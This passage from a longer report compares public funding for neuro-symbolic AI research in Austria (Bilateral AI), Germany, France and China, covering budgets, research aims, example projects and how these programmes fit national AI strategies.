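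Even a fully funded NSF might not favour another institute. *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise* (Jane Edwards, 2026) summarises a July 2026 report in which Kratsios recommends moving money from established institutions to individual researchers and new, more agile organisations. Under that policy, supporters of neuro-symbolic AI would probably do better applying for grants to solve particular problems, as the Penn State researchers did, than asking for a centre devoted to the method.

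## European research clusters that combine learning and logic

Austria has already funded a research cluster, Bilateral AI, whose researchers aim to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Its public grant of €19.8 million over five years is close to the $20 million Carchidi wants the US government to spend on a similar American institute. Germany has a related cluster in Darmstadt, and France has an institute in Toulouse that has worked on hybrid AI for systems that need certification.

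### Money and people

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) funds basic research with public money. FWF's *Bilateral Artificial Intelligence* lists the grant as €19,760,512 from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2029. According to FWF's *Austria's next Clusters of Excellence set to launch*, FWF pays 60% of the cost and the participating institutions pay the other 40% from their own budgets. The total is therefore about €33 million, or €6.6 million a year.

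The cluster has six partners. Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), TU Wien and Graz University of Technology have shares of 23% each, and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) has 18%. The University of Klagenfurt and WU Vienna, a business university, account for the rest. FWF will evaluate the cluster after five years, and if the result is positive, the researchers can apply for five more. ISTA's *Bilateral AI* puts the possible ten-year total at €70 million.

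Sepp Hochreiter, a machine-learning researcher at JKU, directs the cluster's research. Five of the eight board members specialise in logic or symbolic AI and three in machine learning. One of the five, Thomas Eiter, lists the planned staff in his slides about the cluster, *Bilateral Artificial Intelligence*: 35 senior researchers, five leaders of young research groups, 15 postdocs and 60 doctoral students.

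Each doctoral student has one supervisor from symbolic AI and one from machine learning, and takes compulsory courses in both. Eiter presents the two fields as divided, with symbolic AI applying logic and discrete mathematics to tables and graphs, and machine learning applying probability and continuous mathematics to images and text. Training sixty people in both could well be the cluster's most lasting contribution.

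### From a football question to a power grid

The cluster's goal is "Broad AI", a term that Eiter credits to François Chollet. Broad AI can handle many kinds of problem and adapt to new ones, but does not match people at everything. The work is divided into eight modules: graph-based structures, context, knowledge and learning, reasoning, causality, explainable AI, ethical AI systems, and demonstration and benchmarking.

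Eiter's example projects differ a lot in ambition. In one, a language model answers "Brazil" when asked which country won the 2022 football World Cup, while the bilateral version, which combines the model with a knowledge graph, answers "Argentina". Commercial chatbots now routinely look up facts, so this problem hardly needs a new kind of AI. In another project, an autonomous agent receives explicit rules, including a list of forbidden actions. This resembles a shield, and the cluster has relevant expertise. Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology, one of the cluster's senior researchers, co-wrote a 2018 paper that Marra and colleagues use as their main reference on shielding.

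The most ambitious example is a smart grid, an electricity network that has to cope with changing weather, damaged lines, and power that flows both to and from buildings. Eiter argues that current AI can't manage such a grid and that people can manage only small, simple ones. If a storm brought down a line, a neural network could forecast the next hour's demand, and a symbolic program could then search for a combination of open and closed switches that supplies every district without overloading a cable. An engineer could read the switching plan before it took effect and see which cable's limit ruled out a simpler plan. The plan could still cause an overload if the forecast was wrong.

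According to FWF's summary, fairness, transparency and explainability are top priorities of the project. Eiter lists six research challenges, including using symbolic methods to make neural systems explainable. None of the six is about whether learned concepts keep their intended meanings or whether people can use the explanations, but he marks the list as incomplete.

### The reasons for funding it

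When the cluster launched in February 2025, Hochreiter said that chatbots based on language models could not think logically, according to stol.it's *Forscher arbeiten an KI mit mehr Weltverständnis*. Eiter's slides also list planning and verification among the failures of language models. This part of the case is now as outdated as Carchidi's, because language models have since proved famous theorems and one has solved more planning tasks than the best classical planner.

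Hochreiter also gave an example of missing common sense. A self-driving car encounters a plastic bag on the road and has to decide whether it can drive over it. This requires the knowledge that something the wind can blow about is not very solid. Engineers could write that as a rule, but the car would still need a network to recognise the bag and detect that the wind is moving it. The driving model in the earlier case went wrong at this recognition step.

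Hochreiter's argument about resources has held up better. When he made it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that was supposedly cheap to make. He said that his side had the technology but had never had the team or the computing resources to devise and test such a model. He saw Europe's opportunity in small models for factories and logistics, which don't require detailed knowledge of Goethe or the Renaissance. If written rules reduce how much such a model has to learn, they help a region with less computing power more than one with plenty.

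The partners and the government also give a political reason. JKU's *AI Made in Austria* contrasts the cluster with the race between the United States, China and large corporations, and JKU's rector, Stefan Koch, wants AI that reflects European values. Peter Hanke, Austria's innovation minister, presents the country as a pioneer of trustworthy and explainable AI. European law creates less demand for symbolic methods than these statements suggest, because a purely neural system could satisfy the EU AI Act's transparency duty.

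Hybrid methods do not by themselves make Europe independent of foreign companies. At the cluster's first summer school, in July 2025, participants used large language models to translate problems from ordinary language into formal notation, then solved them with symbolic tools. TU Wien CAIML's *CAIML PhD Candidates Florentina Voboril and Alexander Beiser Attend Inaugural BilAI Summer School* describes the exercise as a perfect embodiment of the cluster's mission. Logic-LM and Amazon's policy checker use the same design, which DARPA would call tacked-on reasoning. A European institution that uses this design still has to build or obtain a language model.

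### What 252 publications show

By June 2026, about 20 months into the grant, FWF's page for the cluster listed 252 publications, with 182 citations in total, and five scientific awards. Low citation counts are normal for papers this new. The publication total overstates the number of separate results because some papers appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. At least one listed preprint, on reducing bias in language models, dates from September 2024, the month before the grant began.

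The papers' titles range from proof systems for logic programs to music recommendation and voting. Many would fit in an ordinary department of logic or machine learning. Others directly address the cluster's purpose, including a study of design patterns for neurosymbolic systems and StreamLLM, which uses a language model to speed up a solver.

StreamLLM relies on streamliners, which are extra constraints that narrow a search. Suppose a school needs a timetable, and the language model suggests putting all science lessons in the morning. The solver then has far fewer timetables to consider, and any it finds also satisfies the school's original rules. If it finds none, the added constraint may have ruled out every valid timetable, so the solver has to drop it and search again. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce an invalid timetable. Similarly, a bad construction from AlphaGeometry's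 language model could waste time but couldn't produce an invalid proof.

FWF's announcement contains no numerical targets like those of ANSR and CLARA. It describes a successful cluster as one that combines excellent research with teaching, support for young researchers, and exchange with business and the public. That suits basic research, where nobody can know in advance which results will matter. But a cluster could also produce hundreds of good papers if its logicians and machine-learning researchers kept working separately. The 2029 evaluators would learn more by asking which results needed both kinds of expertise. The module on demonstration and benchmarking could provide comparisons with purely neural systems.

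### Reasonable AI in Darmstadt

Germany's cluster, Reasonable AI, started in 2026 and runs until 2032. The federal and state governments fund it, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) administers the money. TU Darmstadt's *RAI* lists the partner universities as Tübingen, Frankfurt, Würzburg, Bremen and Saarland. *Reasonable and safe* reports that the project won its funding in a multi-stage national competition.

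The researchers use "reasonable" in several senses. According to TU Darmstadt, their models are meant to train in a decentralised way, keep improving, build up abstract knowledge of the world, and have an innate ability to reason and adapt. In TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Mira Mezini, a computer scientist who speaks for the cluster, promises AI that is "reasonable, efficient and adaptable".

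These are mostly abilities that a system should have, whereas Bilateral AI is an attempt to join two methods. The Darmstadt researchers call their approach "learning-centered". They could succeed with a network that learns to reason without any readable rules, which in Austria would count as a failure of the neuro-symbolic idea. Decentralised training could also spread the computing over many sites, so the Darmstadt project addresses Hochreiter's concern about resources, though with less emphasis on logic.

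### Toulouse, certification and protein design

ANITI, the institute in Toulouse, approaches hybrid AI through certification, which means showing that a system meets stated requirements before and while people rely on it. Marra and colleagues, including Thomas Schiex of ANITI, explain that a symbolic layer helps because it can check a requirement every time the system runs, whereas evaluating a model once shows only how it behaved in the test.

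Such checks can require far more computation than training, because a rough signal is enough for training but not for a certificate. When a full guarantee isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest calculating bounds on the probability of failure, certifying single components, or limiting the guarantee to specified operating conditions. ANSR's guarantee is of the last kind, since it applies only in the assured region, the streets wide enough for a proof to cover.

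Schiex's work on proteins applies the method at a scale that many neuro-symbolic systems can't reach. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A designer may want a protein that folds into a certain shape, has a given electric charge and contains some amino acids only a limited number of times. Marra and colleagues note that neural networks that generate sequences directly have trouble reliably satisfying such combinations of requirements.

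In the hybrid design, training produces scores for how well amino acids go together at different positions, and a solver called Toulbar2 then searches for a sequence that scores well and meets the designer's constraints. Training is difficult because a chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, and turning scores into exact probabilities would mean adding up all of them. The researchers instead use a shortcut called pseudolikelihood, which hides one amino acid at a time and measures how well the scores predict it from the other 99. That takes 20 comparisons at each position, or 2,000 in all. According to Marra and colleagues, this allows training on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids.

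The problem of the pedestrian and the red light also does not arise with proteins, because amino acids are already exact symbols and no network has to recognise them. The solver can therefore guarantee the charge or the count. Whether the protein folds as intended depends on the learned scores, and only laboratory tests can confirm it.

### Picking an approach and naming one in a strategy

A research cluster can pick an approach with little risk to anyone else. Hochreiter and his colleagues proposed the method, an international jury recommended their project, and the grant ends after five years unless they justify a renewal. FWF approved a cluster on ageing at the same time, and neither decision obliges other Austrian researchers to work on those topics.

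When a national strategy names an approach, officials can use the strategy to steer grants, teaching and government purchases, even where the people involved don't believe in the method. This gives a neglected method much more support, but it also makes the damage more widespread if the forecast is wrong, as the Japanese government found with its logic computers.

The European plans are mostly more general. The introduction to the European Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025), the Apply AI strategy in English, lists advanced general-purpose models, AI agents, digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems) and small specialised models. Hochreiter's small industrial models would fit the last group whether or not they contained any logic. The German government's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* lists AI as a whole as one of six key technologies, which also include fusion and biotechnology.

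Austria's research cluster is only loosely connected to its government's priorities. The government's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an update of its 2021 strategy, has two pillars, trustworthy AI and an "AI ecosystem". Hanke went further in a July 2026 press release, APA-OTS's *Größte KI-Sommerschule Europas startet in Wien* (2026), saying that his ministry systematically supports hybrid systems that join symbolic knowledge with machine learning, and that Austria does not rely on computing power alone.

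Four months later Alexander Pröll, a state secretary in the same government, presented a new AI agenda that put computing power first. APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) describes his proposal for a European community that would pool computing capacity, as an earlier one did with coal and steel after the Second World War. He also wants a national mission for "physical AI" in machines, factories and energy systems, which would begin by choosing one field of application with industry and researchers. Like the American institutes, the mission would start from a problem and leave the method open. The agenda is a basis for public discussion, and the full strategy is due in the first half of 2027, so Hanke's preference may still be included.

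Much of Europe's support for neuro-symbolic AI comes through individual projects in which researchers chose the method themselves. RobustifAI, a project in the EU's Horizon Europe programme, combines neural and symbolic methods to make generative AI more reliable. *New Horizon Europe project RobustifAI* (2025), an announcement from one of its partners, gives a total budget of €9.3 million. The European Research Council and the Flemish government funded *DeepLog* (2026), a software framework for building neuro-symbolic systems from interchangeable parts.

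Public money also supported the research on reasoning shortcuts, which companies selling neuro-symbolic systems have little reason to fund. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge grants from the EU, the Netherlands, Italy, the United Kingdom and Flanders for their overview of the subject.

### What the CNRS workshop wants from public research

In October 2026 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, held a workshop on neurosymbolic methods, and the paper by Marra and colleagues grew out of one of its working groups. They see the best opportunities for neuro-symbolic AI in efficiency, enforceable constraints, certification and meaningful explanations.

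They advise academic researchers to develop foundational ideas and, in most cases, not to compete with industry for the next "killer app", because companies have too great an advantage in computing power and data, including copyrighted data. The largest companies' planned spending on AI and data centres for 2025 was roughly 40,000 times Bilateral AI's yearly budget, including partners' contributions.

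Marra and colleagues want academics to keep working on applications, because a realistic application can expose weaknesses that a toy task hides and show whether a hybrid system does something a neural one can't. They also want researchers to report energy, cost and computing needs alongside accuracy, and to reconsider using large models where simpler tools would do. They say it is still a hypothesis that written knowledge leads to smaller models and less training data, and they warn that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a system worse.

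One of their open problems seems especially suited to public research. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a network, a solver or a piece of ordinary software separately, but nobody has a general theory of when those guarantees carry over to the complete system. The refund agent with an unguarded store-credit tool shows that a system can be unsafe even when one of its components is sound. A general theory would help every company that builds such agents, so no single company has much incentive to pay for it.

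Marra and colleagues suggest, more questionably, that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model sufficiently. But passengers would also have trusted the car that confused pedestrians with red lights, so someone has to inspect a model's concepts before deciding that it deserves trust.

Bilateral AI's publicity goes against the workshop's main advice. JKU's launch announcement promises problem-solving well beyond ChatGPT's, which puts a €33 million project in direct competition with the best-funded companies in the world, and ChatGPT has improved a lot since February 2025. The smart grid fits the advice much better. Its rules are explicit and mistakes are expensive, and researchers could test a hybrid controller against a neural one and existing grid software by simulating the failure of a line that had not failed in any earlier data or test.

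## China's state funding for explainable next-generation AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a major state funder of basic research, began funding a research plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods" in 2022. "Generalizable" here means a method works across many fields and kinds of data. One of the plan's aims is to combine rules with learning. But the yearly project guides show that most of the money goes to other work, and none of the 2026 research directions was about logic.

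### Three scientific questions

The first guide, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, credits neural networks with important advances but describes them as hard to explain, vulnerable to doctored inputs, dependent on large amounts of data and computing, and weakly grounded in theory. NSFC wanted to combine rules with learning to break open the "black box". It also wanted the plan to help China lead in international competition.

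The plan has three core questions, which have stayed the same since:

1. Why does deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) work?
2. How can rules and learning be combined into accurate, explainable methods that don't need large amounts of labelled data?
3. How can the new methods help scientists?

Only the second question is about neuro-symbolic AI. Work on the first question is mostly mathematics, such as explaining why a network's error sometimes jumps in the middle of training. That could help engineers train better models, but it wouldn't explain to anyone at the recycling plant why the network mistook a glass jar for a battery.

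The guides give no total budget or end date, but both can be estimated. The four-year projects from 2025 and the three-year projects from 2026 all end in December 2029. NSFC's *关于征集2026年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告* (2025), the same department's call for ideas for new plans, assumes eight years and 200 million yuan for each. An eight-year plan starting in 2022 would also end in 2029, and the yearly calls so far add up to roughly 200 million yuan, or about $28 million. That is well below the $46.6 million DARPA budgeted for ANSR, although NSFC's figures cover only direct costs, and a dollar probably pays for more research in China.

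### One direction in a long list

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) listed combining data-driven machine learning with knowledge-driven symbolic computing as a research direction in 2022 and again in its *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). The direction was in the category of small, exploratory projects, which received about 800,000 yuan ($110,000) each over three years.

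NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* moved logic up to the larger projects, worth about 3 million yuan each. Their first research direction covered developing methods that combine logical reasoning, knowledge and rules, but it also included new neural networks for images and molecules, so it's unclear how much of the money had to go to logic.

NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) made the most specific call, for methods that integrate logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically. Researchers would build databases of formal mathematics, improve the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements, and develop better proof algorithms. AlphaProof had used much the same components a year earlier.

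This was one of nine directions competing for about six larger projects, so it may have received no money. A single project would have taken 5–6% of that year's funding. NSFC offered 8–12 million yuan, about three or four times as much, for a general-purpose large model that stores memory separately from reasoning. That project also included building a database of formal theorems, which suggests that NSFC regards formal mathematics partly as training material for large models.

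NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) includes formal logic only as a test case. One project must build a platform on which AI agents prepare training data, and then test its agents on at least three scientific tasks, such as reasoning in Lean.

| Year | Directions | Direction on logic or symbolic knowledge | Planned funding, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | machine learning with symbolic computing | 34–44 |
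| 2023 | 18 | machine learning with symbolic computing | 20–24, plus the larger projects |
| 2024 | 19 | logical reasoning, knowledge and rules | about 38 |
| 2025 | 17 | logic and deep learning for theorem proving | 48–60 |
| 2026 | 11 | none | 22–30 |

The 2026 directions include fusion reactors, aircraft engines and the analysis of tissue samples. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a recent NSFC call as part of a long-term effort to spread AI through the sciences, with fairly modest funding for each project.

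### Physical laws in place of logic

The plan contains more work on rules than the table suggests, because many projects build in laws of physics. In 2026, for example, NSFC wanted generative models whose results strictly obey conservation laws.

Suppose 10 litres of water a second flow into a pipe that splits in two, and a network predicts flows of 6.3 and 3.9 litres in the branches. The total is 10.2, which is impossible. A final layer could subtract half the excess from each prediction, giving 6.2 and 3.8. The flows would then add up correctly for every input, but nobody would know why the network had predicted 6.3, and the true flows might be 5 and 5. Such a rule gives people control over one property of the output without making the network interpretable.

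Another 2026 project has a looser standard. Its "world model", which predicts how a scene will develop so that a robot can plan, is allowed to violate constraints such as conservation of energy up to 5% of the time. If that means 5% of predicted steps, and the violations are independent, a ten-step prediction has about a 40% chance of at least one violation. A robot would still need a separate check before acting on a prediction.

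NSFC's targets for reducing training data can be demanding. One of the larger projects in 2022 had to reach the same accuracy with less than one ten-thousandth of the training examples, on at least three kinds of data. Even NeurASP's data saving on Sudoku was smaller than that. The project also had to be "explainable", but NSFC gave no measure for this. NSFC doesn't ask researchers in any of its guides to test explanations on people, or to check that learned concepts match their names.

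### Zhang Bo's third generation

NSFC's pairing of knowledge with data resembles an idea from Zhang Bo, one of China's first AI researchers. He and his Tsinghua University colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang set it out in *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Chinese in 2020. In their account, the first generation was symbolic AI, which relied on knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The second generation is neural networks, which use data instead of knowledge. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, and they argue that it should be explainable and robust.

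DARPA's three waves start with the same two stages, but DARPA defines its third wave by what a machine can do, while Zhang and his colleagues define their third generation largely by what goes into the machine. A language model that could reason through an unfamiliar situation might belong to the third wave, but it would also have to use knowledge to belong to the third generation.

Zhang and his colleagues consider two ways of bringing knowledge into AI systems, and hope eventually to combine them. One keeps symbols separate from the network's vectors (lists of numbers) and links the two. The other turns the symbols into vectors, so a network can process everything. The second would be easier to train, but only the first would keep rules that people can read and edit, so a third-generation system is not necessarily interpretable.

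The NSFC guides don't cite the paper. Their wording is close enough to the paper's to suggest an influence, but combining the two traditions was already a common idea among researchers by then.

### What the national plans support

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) includes methods that are both data-driven and guided by knowledge. It lists them under big-data intelligence, one of eight areas of basic theory, which also include brain-inspired and quantum computing. The plan therefore supports combining data and knowledge but does not give it priority. Revista IDEES similarly lists knowledge computing and reasoning among the key technologies in Chinese policy, together with perception and movement.

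The Ministry of Science and Technology's projects under the 2017 plan were much larger than NSFC's. Its 2022 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), set aside 472 million yuan for 16 tasks, more than ten times NSFC's budget for explainable AI that year. The call's five main themes were big data, combining different media, groups of agents, human-machine cooperation, and autonomous systems.

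AI Plus, a State Council policy (2025), mainly aims to get nearly every industry to adopt AI by 2035. It encourages research along several technical paths, which leaves room for neuro-symbolic methods but gives them no special status. According to Li (2026), in *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026*, the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) calls for more self-reliance in science and technology and more long-term, stable support. Both goals could help basic research in almost any field, including neuro-symbolic AI.

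In late 2024 NSFC announced a smaller programme, worth 35 million yuan, in its *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024). It called for research that starts "from logic, rules and rationality" and avoids a blind race for computing power. Eight of the programme's twelve directions mention large models, even though that wording sounds like a case for symbolic AI. Their aims include making such models smaller, safer and more sensitive to emotions. In the direction closest to neuro-symbolic AI, researchers use knowledge to build more reliable training data, so that models make fewer things up. This would improve the models without giving users a trace to read.

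The government's large AI programme moved further towards practical uses in 2026. Its first open call that year, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, from the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence, has six tasks, mostly on AI agents, data and computing for scientists. One task is to build tools that catch false statements in AI-generated science. The tools must detect at least 90% of invented citations, flag claims that violate scientific laws, and record the evidence so that others can audit it.

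Symbolic methods would suit parts of that task. A program can check whether a cited paper exists or whether an equation balances, and its records would be easy to inspect. But the call doesn't specify a method, and a second language model could do much of the checking. The tools must also reduce the average rate of false statements by at least 15%, but it is unclear whether that figure is relative or in percentage points. A model that now gets 20% of its statements wrong might have to improve to 17% in the first case or 5% in the second.

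### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which has public backing, pursues the most prominent Chinese alternative to scaling up language models. Song-Chun Zhu, formerly a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. His slogan is "small data, big task". He wants an agent to learn many tasks from little data, using models of physics and of others' minds, and to act on its own values. He compares systems trained on huge datasets to parrots, and the intelligence he wants to that of a crow that drops nuts on a road so cars will crack them.

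In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated child whose abilities it compared to those of a three- or four-year-old. The institute's researchers also designed the Tong Test to evaluate general intelligence. It can help them develop Tong Tong, but a fair comparison with language models would need a neutral test.

Some of the institute's published research is neuro-symbolic in the strict sense. In *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2024), Qing Li and his colleagues describe a system that works in three steps. For the command "jump twice":

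1. A neural network turns the input into symbols, here "jump" and "twice".
2. A parser arranges the symbols in a tree, with "jump" below "twice".
3. Small programs compute the result from the bottom up. The program for "jump" produces one jump, and the program for "twice" repeats it.

The system learned the trees and the programs from examples of inputs and correct results. It scored 100% on SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether a system can understand new combinations of familiar commands. A person can read each program and see where an answer came from. However, SCAN has a tiny artificial vocabulary, and its words are already symbols, so it doesn't test whether a system can recognise things like pedestrians in photographs.

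BIGAI also uses language models. In 2024, its researchers introduced LEO, an agent that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes and acts in them. LEO is built around Vicuna, an existing language model.

### Whether China is betting on this approach

American advocates sometimes cite competition with China as a reason to fund neuro-symbolic AI. The Chinese state does fund such research, and combining rules with learning has been an official NSFC goal for five years. But a country betting on an approach would presumably give it a large or growing share of its funding.

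NSFC's plan for explainable AI is one of 17 major research plans listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). Its 2026 budget of 22–30 million yuan is less than a tenth of 1% of NSFC's science fund for the year, which CGTN (2026) puts at 41.86 billion yuan, and only part of that budget goes to logic. Other programmes may support neuro-symbolic projects that their calls don't mention, but they would have to be many times larger than this plan for neuro-symbolic funding to equal more than a small fraction of the science fund.

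The gap is wider when private spending is included. In February 2025, the technology company Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. That is about 1,900 times the estimated budget of NSFC's entire plan, though not all of Alibaba's spending is for language models.

Some of that private effort produces neuro-symbolic systems in the broad sense. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and ByteDance have trained language models to write proofs that are checked by the proof checker Lean, which is very close to what NSFC asked for in 2025. They added the checker to the language models they were already building.
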